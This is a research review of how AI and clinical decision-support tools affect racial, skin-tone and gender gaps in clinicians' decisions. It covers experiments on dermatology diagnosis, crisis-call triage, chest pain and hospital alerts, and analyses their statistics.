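Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes once they no longer have its advice. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each showed a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the other half the rule was reversed. The simulated AI was right for 50 of 60 samples but wrong for all ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

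In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the advice misclassified 2.2 of these ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, added a phase without AI. The table gives error rates on the samples that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
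|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second experiment, alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third experiment, AI then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third experiment, alone then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making the same mistake as the AI after the researchers switched it off, though their error rates on most other samples stayed close to zero. They also tended to classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of the AI's bias. Practising alone before using the AI did not prevent this. Noticing the AI's errors was not enough to prevent it either, as 81% of participants in the third experiment reported that the AI had made errors.

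None of the experiments required medical expertise, and the second phase followed within minutes. The bias concerned the colour of cells, so the results do not show that a doctor would absorb a bias against women or Black patients. Doctors can weigh a model's advice against years of experience. But they often get no prompt correction when they are wrong, which makes a learned mistake harder to shed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions.

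The 2026 paper also tested warnings in its last experiment, with 243 people from Prolific. Some participants read beforehand that AI can be biased and make mistakes. While the AI was on, they made its error almost as often as users who had not been warned (32% compared with 35%), and far more often than people who worked alone (4%). After the AI was turned off, the rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for those who had never used it. The warned group's rate was then not significantly different from either of the others. A warning may therefore reduce how often people repeat a biased AI's error after they stop using it, but do little to protect the patients they see while using it.

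### From a 3-point bias to a 15-point one

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a model and then to other people. Their experiments involved 1,401 participants recruited through Prolific.

Fifty people each looked briefly at 100 sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image model on these answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

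The model amplified the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When trained on correct labels with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it showed a 3-point bias. When trained on random labels with the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time. If the faces don't help to predict a label, the model's best strategy is to give the more common answer every time. Medical labels are inconsistent too. If doctors often disagree about a psychiatric diagnosis but lean slightly towards schizophrenia for Black patients, a model trained on their diagnoses could lean much further.

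Another 50 people then worked with the biased model. They answered first, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before they worked with the model, and 61.4% of the time in the last block of trials with it. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

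People who saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's did not become more biased. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, while people who saw the AI's answers changed theirs in 33%. When the AI's answers were presented as another person's, participants still became more biased, but less so. Both the stronger bias in the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have contributed to the increase in participants' bias.

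The image generator Stable Diffusion produced pictures of White men 85% of the time when asked for a financial manager. In an experiment that dealt directly with race and gender, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. After they saw Stable Diffusion's pictures, the share who picked the White man rose from 32% to 38%. In a comparison group that saw abstract patterns, the share went from 28% to 27%.

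The same process can improve judgement. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. But participants thought a biased algorithm had influenced them less than the accurate one, although both had influenced them equally. Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long these effects last.

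### Corrective or amplifier

AI is most useful as a corrective when its errors are independent of the clinician's. Developers can make this more likely by training models on labels that clinicians did not produce, as one model was trained on patients' own reports of knee pain. A model is also more consistent than a group of doctors who vary in mood, workload and opinions, and researchers can test it with thousands of cases that differ only in the patient's race. If they find a bias, the developer can fix it in every hospital that uses the software, faster than a training course could change thousands of doctors. Changing what the cost-based risk score predicted removed most of its bias in the manufacturer's data.

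AI may amplify clinicians' bias because it shares the errors of the clinicians whose records it learned from, and many clinicians may use the same model. If two doctors each miss 30% of women's heart attacks independently, a woman who sees both has a 9% chance that both will miss hers. If both rely on the same software, that chance could approach 30%. Doctors' biases can also run in opposite directions and partly cancel out across a hospital, but a single model biases everyone who uses it in the same direction. People may also trust the model more than they would trust a colleague with the same track record.

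Both arguments are sound, and they can apply to the same software in different hospitals. Which one applies depends on the net correction in each patient group, which is the share of decisions that the AI changes from wrong to right minus the share it changes from right to wrong. If the net correction is larger for the group that clinicians diagnose less accurately, the accuracy gap narrows, at least until that group overtakes the other. If it is smaller, the gap grows.

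To measure how the two errors combine, a hospital could record the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision, and compare all three with the correct diagnosis. Groh and colleagues had physicians answer in this order in an experiment on patients with different skin tones. Answering first may change how clinicians use the advice, so it is more reliable to randomly assign cases to clinicians with or without AI. Either way, the correct diagnosis must come from something other than the clinician's own judgment, such as a later test or the patient's outcome. The hospital would also need to repeat the comparison over time, because clinicians who have picked up the model's bias will do worse when working without the model, which will make the model appear to help.

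## Experiments that measure the gap between patients with and without AI

To find out whether AI widens a gap in care, researchers need to know how often clinicians are right about each of two patient groups, both with and without AI. Few experiments provide all four figures, and even the figures without AI are scarce. For *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) searched two medical databases in June 2026 and included only 16 studies that compared how accurately doctors or medical students diagnosed disease in lighter and darker skin.

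Sample size is one obstacle. If clinicians get about half of their decisions right, researchers can measure the gap to within about 6 percentage points using a thousand independent decisions, half for each patient group. If clinicians make half of those thousand decisions with AI and half without, the change in the gap is uncertain by about 12 points either way. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by having the same clinicians answer before and after they see the AI's advice, because differences in skill between clinicians then matter less.

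### Skin disease on light and dark skin

The largest experiment with doctors, *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024), took place on a website. Participants came from 39 countries and included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians, along with trainees and other doctors. The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. About a third of the photographs showed dark skin, meaning the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick types. Most of the 364 photographs showed one of eight diseases that dermatologists had picked because they expected accuracy to differ by skin tone. The rash of Lyme disease, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin.

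For each photograph, the doctor typed up to three possible diagnoses, starting with the most likely. If the AI's suggestion was not among them, the website displayed it, and the doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or put it at the top. The website then revealed the right answer. Doctors knew that the AI made mistakes but not how many.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of two AIs. The weaker one was a real image model. On the eight main diseases, it correctly diagnosed 58% of the photographs of dark skin and 56% of those of light skin. The researchers made the stronger one by replacing 65% of the model's wrong answers with right ones, to imitate a better future system. It was right for 82% of the photographs of dark skin and 84% of those of light skin.

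Dermatologists working alone ranked the correct diagnosis first for 27% of the photographs of the eight main diseases, and primary-care physicians did so for 13%. These rates are low partly because the doctors had to name each disease from one photograph, without a short list to choose from. Across all the photographs, accuracy was lower on dark skin than on light skin, by 5 percentage points for dermatologists and 3 points for primary-care physicians.

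With the weaker AI, accuracy on the eight main diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. But the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin grew by five percentage points (P = 0.008). Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

If the primary-care physicians' gap went from 3 to 8 points, their accuracy must have risen from roughly 14% to 25% on light skin and from 11% to 17% on dark skin. The AI made diagnosis more accurate for patients with dark skin, but they gained only about half as much as patients with light skin.

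Overlap between the AI's mistakes and the physicians' can't explain the smaller gain on dark skin. The physicians were right so rarely that the AI could have corrected many of their mistakes in both groups. On dark skin, the AI was right for 58 of every 100 photographs and the physicians for about 11, so only the AI was right for between 47 and 58. On light skin, the range is 42 to 56. Even if the true figures were 47 for dark skin and 56 for light skin, the difference would be too small to halve the gain.

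The AI's mistakes also did little harm, since doctors replaced a correct leading diagnosis with its suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where it was wrong. The most likely cause is therefore selective adherence, meaning that primary-care physicians made the AI's correct suggestion their leading diagnosis less often when the patient had dark skin.

Groh and colleagues suggest this may happen because the AI prompts doctors to consider diagnoses they had not thought of, and a generalist may not know which of these to rule out on dark skin. For example, a doctor who has seen many red bull's-eye rashes can recognise Lyme disease on light skin as soon as the AI mentions it, but may not know whether the suggestion fits a purple patch on dark skin. Northwestern University's *Racial bias exists in photo-based medical diagnosis despite AI help* quotes Groh as saying "it's not the AI that is biased,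 it's how physicians use it".

The physicians' experience fits this account. Without AI, primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only White patients were 7 percentage points less likely to include the right diagnosis in their list of three for dark skin than for light skin. Two-thirds of all the primary-care physicians in the experiment said their training on darker skin had been insufficient. But the experiment did not vary the doctors' knowledge, so it can't confirm that lack of knowledge caused the unequal gains.

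Screen layout also affected doctors' accuracy with AI. The researchers randomly placed the button for moving the AI's suggestion to the top of the list either above or below the other buttons. When it was below, doctors used it 9 percentage points less often, and accuracy with AI was 12 points lower for dermatologists and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians. A hospital could therefore lose much of an AI's benefit through the placement of a button. Button order had no significant effect on the skin-tone gap.

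The doctors worked from photographs, so they could not touch the skin, change the lighting or ask how long the rash had been there. The Hospitalist quotes a past president of the American Academy of Dermatology who praised the experiment's size but said that a single image "does not fully represent a clinical evaluation". The missing information might matter more for dark skin, if a patient's history helps most when the rash is hard to recognise. In that case the gap would be smaller in a clinic than on the website.

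A specialist may also correct a wrong first diagnosis. Before they saw the AI's advice, primary-care physicians said they would ask a dermatologist about 28% of the cases, and they were 4.4 percentage points more likely to do so for dark skin, so some of the extra errors on dark skin would reach a specialist. The experiment did not measure whether the AI's suggestion changed the doctor's decision about referral. A doctor who accepts a confident but wrong suggestion might decide not to refer the patient.

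### A more accurate AI

The stronger AI seems to have narrowed the primary-care physicians' gap in the 2024 experiment, whereas the weaker one widened it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), who include Groh, report this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* but give no figure for the narrowing. One plausible explanation is that doctors came to trust the stronger AI more, because the website revealed the answer after each photograph and so let them see how reliable their AI was. On the 236 photographs for which both versions made the same suggestion, primary-care physicians changed their list 54% of the time with the weaker AI and 61% with the stronger one. A doctor who has learned to trust the AI may accept its suggestion on dark skin without being able to judge it, which would bring the gains for the two groups closer together. Accepting suggestions this way would also put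 her patients at greater risk when the AI is wrong.

Xu and colleagues then ran their own trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the trial, 153 primary-care physicians each examined 12 photographs and gave up to three diagnoses per photograph. Most of the photographs showed one of four diseases, including Lyme disease and eczema, that doctors in earlier research had diagnosed less accurately on dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79% of the time. Some doctors answered first and then saw the AI's advice, while others saw the advice from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared.

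The doctors' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points, to about a third. The accuracy gap between patients with light and dark skin fell from 4.6 points to 2.9. The relative gap shrank more. A patient with light skin was about 50% more likely than one with dark skin to get the right diagnosis without AI, and about 9% more likely with it.

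Neither gap was statistically significant, however. The plausible range for the gap with AI runs from 1.8 points in favour of dark skin to 7.6 points against it. The original gap of 4.6 points lies well inside that range, so the true gap could have disappeared, stayed the same or grown. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the AI reduced disparities between skin tones, but the doctors' results are too imprecise to establish that.

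The accuracy of the image model that gave the doctors suggestions differed by 5.6 percentage points between skin tones. The doctors may not have encountered the full difference, because the researchers balanced images of light and dark skin within each disease and set how many of the suggestions were correct.

In a parallel experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers had trained this AI to perform similarly on all skin tones, and its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between them. With AI, the participants' accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, and the difference in their accuracy between skin tones fell from 3.3 points to 1.7. Only the first gap was statistically significant, but this does not show that the gap changed, because the plausible ranges overlap heavily (0.9 to 5.7 points without AI and −0.7 to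 4.1 points with it).

Wrong advice cut the public's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI gave only its answer and by 21 points when a language model explained the answer, but it barely changed the doctors' accuracy. Xu and colleagues credit the doctors' expertise, and medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. But the doctors were right only about one time in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose, and the difficulty of the task may partly explain their resilience. It would be risky to assume the same resilience in a task that doctors usually get right, such as diagnosing pneumonia. In the experiment with deliberately biased X-ray models, wrong advice cut clinicians' accuracy by 11 points.

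Showing the AI's advice first did not change doctors' final accuracy. But it increased the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 points among those who saw a language model's explanation. If the AI had been less accurate on dark skin, most of that gap would have appeared in these doctors' diagnoses.

### Instructions and flags from a biased model

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave clinicians advice from a model they had deliberately biased. The participants were 438 clinicians, recruited through hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, all about men having a mental-health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling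 the police, and were instructed to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion. They divided the participants into five groups, one of which had no AI. The other four received advice from a biased or an unbiased version of GPT-2, an early language model, in one of two styles. An *instruction* recommended what the participant should do. A *flag* marked the call for risk of violence without recommending an action, and appeared only when the model detected that risk.

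The table shows the clinicians' odds of calling the police, with 95% ranges in brackets. A figure above 1 means they called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men.

| Advice | African-American, compared with Caucasian | Muslim, compared with no religion mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Instruction, unbiased model | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) |
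| Instruction, biased model | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Flag, unbiased model | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) |
| Flag, biased model | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of the Caucasian men, they would call them for about 26% of the African-American men without AI, 40% with the biased model's instructions and 32% with its flags. Only the rate with instructions differs significantly from 30%.

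Clinical experience did not visibly protect against bias. Participants without it showed much the same pattern as the clinicians, with an odds ratio for African-American men of 1.10 without AI, 1.55 with biased instructions and 1.02 with biased flags.

The evidence that instructions created a bias is stronger than the evidence that flags prevented one. Judging by the published ranges, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as the one between 0.84 and 1.54, but it could easily produce the one between 1.54 and 1.12. Better evidence for flags comes from how closely clinicians followed them. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of calling were 2.82 times as high as when it did not. When it raised a flag instead, the odds were 0.87 times as high as when it did not, so clinicians in effect ignored the flag.

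Clinicians responded to the unbiased model's flags (odds 1.57 times as high), but less than to its instructions (2.74 times as high). A hospital that switched from instructions to flags would therefore probably reduce the harm from a bad model but lose some of the benefit of a good one.

It is also unclear how clinicians knew which flags to ignore. Each saw only one version of the model, and nobody told them whether it was biased. Adam and colleagues point out that the biased model recommended calling the police more often overall, so clinicians may have found its flags excessive. They might be less suspicious of a model that raised too many flags for Black men and too few for White men but a normal number overall.

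The experiment may also have missed a bias that the clinicians already had. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, in phrases such as "he is a practicing Muslim", which could have made participants more careful to avoid bias. Adam and colleagues accept that a name, a voice or a picture might have led to less equal decisions. If so, the biased model would have added to an existing bias rather than created a new one.

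The experiment measured a difference in treatment, not an accuracy gap, because the cases had no agreed correct answers. The decision was not a diagnosis, but it resembles choices clinicians make about patients who might become violent, such as whether to use restraints or call hospital guards.

The researchers made GPT-2 consistently biased with only 2,000 short sentences, which shows how easily a careless developer could do the same by accident. But the resulting bias was strong, whereas in tests of newer language models on emergency cases, changing the patient's race shifted the average urgency by only a few hundredths of a triage level. Clinicians who followed such a model's instructions just as closely would pick up a much smaller bias.

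### One chest-pain script, two patients

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reused the films from the 2021 chest pain experiment. In the films, a White man and a Black woman follow the same script, and clinicians in the 2021 experiment chose the right plan more often for the man. In the new trial, half of the 50 US physicians saw each film. They joined a video meeting with a researcher, watched the patient, looked at the ECG and answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment. They could look things up, but not with a language model.

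After answering each question, the physicians got help from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For the first two questions, they all saw the same prepared response. For the other two, they asked the model their own questions. They did not know that the researchers were comparing patients.

| Patient | Before GPT-4 | After GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% | 18 points |
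| Difference | 16 points | 15 points | about −1 point |

The physicians improved by almost the same amount for both patients, so the gap persisted. Their decisions were better for the Black woman (P < 0.01), the reverse of the gap in 2021. Goh and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that physicians may have taken more care because a researcher was watching, or that bias in medical decisions is not consistent.

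The questions also differed. The 2021 gap was in the choice of plan, while the new trial's gap was in total scores across several questions. Only six physicians in the new trial (12%) chose the guideline plan at first. Even if all six had seen the Black woman, that question could account for less than half of the difference in total scores. The rest must come from the other questions, including two on the evidence for different treatments. A gap on those questions may reflect which physicians happened to be in each group more than how they saw the patient. The new result therefore doesn't directly contradict the earlier one.

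GPT-4 kept suggesting the same answers when Goh and colleagues repeatedly gave it the case with and without the patient's race and gender. The model had an advantage over the physicians because it received the ECG finding in words, while they had to spot a subtle change in the tracing. The researchers doubt that this mattered, since the patient would have fallen in the same risk category without the finding. By May 2024, newer versions of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the guideline plan. A hospital that relied on the trial could therefore have been using a model that gave different advice from the one the researchers tested.

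With 25 physicians in each group, the trial is too small to show that GPT-4 left the gap unchanged. The published statistics suggest that the physicians' improvements varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 of a question. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average improvements is then

**0.9 × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.25 of a question**

The plausible range extends about twice that far in each direction. Half a question out of four is 12 to 13 percentage points, so the gap could have grown from 16 points to 27, or shrunk to 4, without contradicting the result. The data fit equal improvement well (P = 0.88 for a change in the gap), but they also fit a moderate change. A trial like this would need about 320 physicians in each group to reliably detect a change of five points, which is how much the gap widened among primary-care physicians in the skin experiment.

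The trial reused the 2021 films, so it also cannot separate the effects of race and gender. If GPT-4 had widened a gap by race and narrowed one by gender, the two effects could have cancelled out. Damon Centola worked on both chest pain experiments. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Generative AI Can Help Doctors Diagnose Patients*, he says researchers still need to learn in which settings AI can reliably help clinicians make consistent decisions for different patients.

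### The experiments side by side

The table shows the results for doctors and other clinicians. The police-call figures are odds ratios for African-American men, and the other figures are differences in percentage points.

| Experiment | Gap without AI | AI's own gap | Gap with AI | Result | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians, weaker AI | 3 points, against dark skin | 2 points, favouring dark skin | About 8 points | Compounding | Patient history, examination |
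| Groh and colleagues, dermatologists, weaker AI | 5 points, against dark skin | 2 points, favouring dark skin | No significant widening | No detected change | Patient history, examination |
| Xu and colleagues, primary-care physicians | 4.6 points, against dark skin, not significant | 5.6 points between skin tones | 2.9 points, not significant | No detected change | Patient history, examination |
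| Adam and colleagues, biased instructions | 0.84, not significant | Large, created on purpose | 1.54 | New bias | Diagnosis, accuracy, women |
| Adam and colleagues, biased flags | 0.84, not significant | Large, created on purpose | 1.12, not significant | No detected change | Diagnosis, accuracy, women |
| Goh and colleagues, chest pain | 16 points, favouring the Black woman | None found | 15 points | No detected change | Race and gender separately, other cases |

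Only the primary-care physicians in the 2024 skin experiment showed an existing accuracy gap that grew with AI. The effect of the biased instructions in the police-call experiment also fits the broad definition of compounding, but "new bias" describes it better because the clinicians had no detectable bias without AI.

In the clearest case of compounding, the AI was slightly more accurate on dark skin, so an audit of the AI alone would have missed the problem. It widened the gap among generalists but did not significantly widen it among dermatologists, so a hospital that planned to give it to generalists would not have found the problem by testing it with dermatologists.

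None of these experiments paired clinicians who were less accurate for one group with an AI known to be less accurate for the same group. The police-call experiment used a biased model, but its clinicians showed no detectable bias. In the 2024 skin experiment, the doctors' accuracy differed between groups, while the AI's was almost equal. A model trained on the records of less accurate clinicians might share their weakness. The effect of using it would depend on whether clinicians noticed its mistakes, which might be hardest for the group they already diagnosed less accurately.

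Researchers have studied gender even less. The chest pain trial changed gender together with race, the crisis calls were all about men, and the skin experiments compared only skin tone. None of these experiments shows whether an AI would help doctors recognise heart attacks in women as often as in men.

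## Decision support in hospitals and clinics: observed gaps and legal duties

Hospitals have used simple decision support for many years, so researchers can also compare how staff treated real patients before and after a tool was introduced, or in places with and without one. Some of these studies found that a gap between patient groups closed.

### A compulsory checklist against blood clots

Bedridden hospital patients can develop blood clots in the legs, which may break loose and block an artery in the lungs. Blood-thinning drugs prevent many of these clots but can cause bleeding, so doctors must weigh the two risks for each patient. Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore added a compulsory checklist to its software. Doctors enter the patient's risk factors for clots and any reasons to avoid the drugs, and the software then recommends a treatment.

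Lau, Haider and colleagues studied 1,599 trauma patients and 1,942 medical patients in *Eliminating healthcare disparities via mandatory clinical decision support* (2015). The table shows how many were prescribed the recommended treatment, assuming the published figures follow the order in which the researchers name the groups ("black and white").

| Service | Black patients, before | White patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, after |
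|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | 70.1% | 56.6% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 88.0% |

On this reading, White patients had more often missed out. Lau and colleagues conclude that the checklist eliminated the racial disparity on both services, and they report similar findings for men and women among the trauma patients. The conclusion is weaker for the medical patients, who still had a gap of 3.8 points. The P value of 0.082 implies a plausible range from about zero to 8 points, so the gap could have been as wide as before.

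A compulsory checklist makes the doctor consider the same questions for every patient, including those she might otherwise have paid less attention to. It also limits the gap between groups, because two large groups cannot differ by much if nine in ten patients overall get the right prescription. The hospital wanted to improve care for everyone, and its researchers later described the effect on disparities as an unintended benefit.

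Nurses still had to give the drugs, and patients had to accept them. *Using electronic health record system triggers* (Owodunni, Haut and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hospital later found racial differences in the doses patients received, and that refusal was the leading reason for a missed dose. On four units, the software then paged a nurse educator whenever a patient missed a dose. The educator found out why and, if the patient had refused, offered a conversation, a leaflet or a video about clots. Twelve other units carried on as before.

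On the four units, missed doses fell from 7.4% to 4.9% for Black patients and from 10.6% to 6.2% for White patients. On the other units, the rate stayed at 12.3% for Black patients and barely changed for White patients, from 14.6% to 13.9%. The rates on the four units fell by a similar proportion for both groups, which narrowed the difference between them from 3.2 percentage points to 1.3. The alert was only part of the intervention. Its purpose was to send an educator to the bedside, and the educator reached only 272 of the 726 patients who qualified for a visit.

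### Aspirin in pregnancy

Low-dose aspirin can help prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had been recommending it to few eligible patients. The hospital added a prompt to the electronic record. The conference abstract *Elimination of a Threefold Racial Disparity in Aspirin Recommendation* (Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared six months in 2019–20 with the same six months in 2023–24.

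The share of eligible patients who received a recommendation rose from 10.4% to 82.1% among Black patients and from 26.5% to 77.6% among other patients. Black patients' rate had been 16 points lower and was now 4.5 points higher, though the new difference was not statistically significant. But judging by the percentages, the second period included only about 30 eligible Black patients, so their true rate could still have been several points lower than that of other patients.

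The prompt can't have produced the whole improvement directly, because it appeared for only 40% of eligible patients. Even if doctors recommended aspirin to all of them, they must also have recommended it to more than 60% of the rest. Some of the rest were already taking aspirin, which stopped the prompt from appearing. Wong and colleagues suggest that doctors had also learned from the prompt and changed their habits. If so, counting alerts would understate the tool's benefit.

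Rates of high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy did not change, though a study of this size could easily miss a real benefit. The study found that doctors recommended the drug more equally, but it did not show that patients were healthier.

### What else could have closed the gap

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. The two periods at Cedars-Sinai were four years apart, with a pandemic between them. New staff, new guidance or a campaign about Black mothers' health could have raised the rates without any prompt. Hospitals also have more reason to write up their results when a gap has closed.

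The second Johns Hopkins study addressed part of this problem by also following units without the alert. If a hospital-wide campaign had persuaded patients to accept their injections, missed doses should have fallen on those units too. But the researchers chose the four units with the alert for convenience rather than at random, and these units already had fewer missed doses than the others. Their nurses may also have been more willing to make the scheme work.

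Roberts, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Use of Clinical Decision Support Tools*, compared clinics that had a tool with clinics that didn't, using 2015 and 2016 data from 576 US primary-care practices, most of them small. The tools were prompts in the electronic record, standing orders that let other staff carry out specific tasks, and registries of patients due for care. They measured four kinds of care that prevent heart disease: aspirin, blood pressure control, cholesterol treatment and help to stop smoking.

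The largest racial gap was in blood pressure, which was controlled in 68.1% of White patients and 62.9% of Black patients. Men did about four points better than women on both aspirin and cholesterol, while women did slightly better on blood pressure and smoking. The tools were not associated with smaller gaps by race or sex. In the one significant result, practices that built chronic disease guidelines into prompts or standing orders had a smoking gap 3.8 points more favourable to men. Roberts and colleagues made 24 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in five.

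This is weak evidence against the tools. Putting prevention guidelines into prompts or standing orders could plausibly have narrowed the gap in blood pressure control between White and Black patients by as much as 6.9 points or widened it by as much as 0.3. A reduction of 6.9 points would more than close the average gap. The practices also chose whether to use the tools, so if those with the largest gaps were the most eager to install prompts, a helpful prompt could appear to have no effect. The survey recorded whether a practice had a tool but not how staff used it, so a practice whose doctors dismissed every prompt would still count as a user.

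### Nearly three million alerts in New York

In *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates*, Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,849,606 alerts about 258,254 primary-care patients at a New York health system. The alerts came from one year before the pandemic and one year after its acute phase. They counted an alert as successful if the clinician acted on it, for example by placing an order, but not if the clinician only acknowledged or dismissed it. Clinicians saw six or seven alerts per visit and acted on 14.65% of them, or about one per visit.

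Clinicians acted on alerts about 2% less often for Black patients than for White patients, and more often for Asian and Hispanic patients, but none of the differences by race was significant after the researchers adjusted for which alert had appeared and which clinician saw it. The difference by type of visit was much larger, with clinicians acting about 30% less often in follow-up and acute visits than in the visits used for comparison. In a separate analysis that held the category of alert constant, clinicians acted about 6% less often for women than for men. If they acted on 15 of every 100 alerts for men, they would act on about 14 of every 100 for women.

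The kinds of alert differed by patients' race far more than the responses did. The table compares each kind with alerts about preventive care, adjusting for age, illness, type of visit and other factors. For example, the 0.45 for medication alerts means that their ratio to preventive-care alerts was less than half as high for Black patients as for White patients.

| Kind of alert | Black patients, compared with White | Women, compared with men |
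|---|---|---|
| Chronic disease | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Screening | 1.14 | 12.10 |
| Medication | 0.45 | 1.98 |
| Social circumstances | 2.48 | 2.94 |

Some of these differences are probably harmless. Women would get many more screening alerts than men if most of those alerts concerned breast or cervical cancer. It is harder to interpret why Black patients got fewer medication alerts. Alerts triggered by prescriptions will appear less often for patients who get fewer prescriptions, so unequal treatment could produce unequal alerts even if the software follows the same rule for everyone. The alerts about social circumstances seem poorly targeted, since patients from more vulnerable neighbourhoods were less likely to trigger them.

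Adjusting for the alert therefore leaves one possible source of unequal care out of the comparison, just as adjusting for triage level can. Clinicians might respond to an alert in the same way for either of two patients, but one of them may never get the alert. The study also did not establish whether each alert was right, and dismissing a pointless alert is good practice, so the results can't confirm or rule out selective adherence.

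Viswanadham and colleagues also estimated how much the mix of alerts affected clinicians' responses to each group. This *mediation analysis* splits a difference into an indirect part, due to the groups getting different kinds of alert, and a direct part that remains when the kind of alert is the same. For alerts about social circumstances, the indirect effect of race was an odds ratio of about 1.8 × 10²⁸. No real effect could be that large, and the researchers warn that the model may be unstable. One likely cause is that Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients received almost none of these alerts. When a group has close to zero cases, this type of model can produce a nearly unlimited ratio.

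The method is also flawed because it ignores how rare each kind of alert is. It multiplies, on a logarithmic scale, how much more often a group gets a kind of alert by how much less often clinicians act on that kind. Suppose 1% of men's alerts and 2% of women's concern social circumstances, and clinicians almost never act on those but treat all other alerts alike. Women's alerts would then lead to action about 1% less often overall. But with the study's own estimate of how seldom clinicians act on social alerts, the method would give a reduction of more than 95%. The same model's estimate that the mix of alerts cut the odds of action for women by 69% therefore deserves little trust.

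### A prompt that mentions race

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, part of the Mass General Brigham system, tried a more direct approach to inequities in cardiology admissions. Patients with heart failure can go to cardiology or general medicine. Mass General Brigham's *Clinical Decision Support System Helps Address Health Inequities in Cardiology Admissions* reports that 66.6% of White patients went to cardiology between 2008 and 2017, compared with 53.1% of Black patients and 52.6% of Latino patients.

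The hospital then added a message to the electronic record that appeared when a doctor assigned a Black or Latino patient with heart failure to general medicine. It reminded the doctor that access had been unequal and suggested cardiology, unless the patient had another medical reason to be in general medicine. The message appeared 210 times, and doctors redirected 125 of the patients to cardiology. Doctors responded to it much more often than the New York clinicians responded to their alerts, perhaps because it appeared only once or twice a week.

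The project's lead author, Bram Wispelwey, said that the 125 redirected patients made up in number for ten years of unequal access. The earlier figures support his arithmetic, since about 90 more Black and Latino patients would have gone to cardiology if they had gone at the same rate as White patients. But the patients who benefited were not the ones who had missed out, and without a comparison group it is unclear how many of the 125 would have reached cardiology anyway. The count also doesn't establish that the gap closed, which would require the rate for White patients over the same period, or show whether the redirected patients lived longer or returned to hospital less often.

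One objection to using race this way is that it treats similar patients differently. A third of the White patients in the earlier data went to general medicine, and some of them may have needed a cardiologist just as much, but the message would not have appeared for them. The message could also have kept other patients out of cardiology if beds there were short. Thirteen of the redirected patients accepted a transfer to a community hospital with a cardiologist's advice, though the hospital saw no sign that this harmed them.

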